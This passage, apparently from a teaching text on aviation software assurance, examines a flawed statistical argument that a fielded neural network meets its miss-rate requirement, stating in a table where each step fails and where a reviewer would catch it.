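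| Step | What is wrong | Where a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| "The miss rates hardly vary, so the procedure produces safe models." | Low variance shows that models score alike. Siblings that all missed 0.5% could have the same spread. | Internal test results, which give the miss rates as well as their spread |
| "Training uses a fixed seed, so the fielded model is typical." | A fixed seed makes a run repeatable. | Training plan, which gives one seed and no reason for choosing it |
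| "The fielded model came from the same procedure, so it also misses about 0.08%." | Retraining on extra images changed the procedure, so the model is not exchangeable with the siblings. | Model development log, which dates the extra images after the seed study |
| "The siblings missed 160 of 200,000 demands, so we are 95% confident that the fielded model is within the limit." | The count covers twenty other models on the same 10,000 demands, so it is neither a test of this model nor 200,000 independent trials. | Software verification cases and procedures, which list the demands |
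| "The fielded model missed only 5 of the 10,000 validation demands." | The developer used those demands to guide the retraining, and five misses would be too many even in a fresh test. | Verification log, which shows that the development team had access |
| "The network in the aircraft therefore meets the requirement." | Nobody tested the converted file. | Software verification results, which have no entry with that file's hash |

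A reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic might approve the argument, since the figures could all be accurate. The reviewer should also question the low spread. With an average of eight misses, independent failures would produce a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, three times the reported one, so the siblings probably missed mostly the same approaches. The developer should find out what conditions those approaches share, then test the converted file on fresh demands that include those conditions as often as they occur in service.
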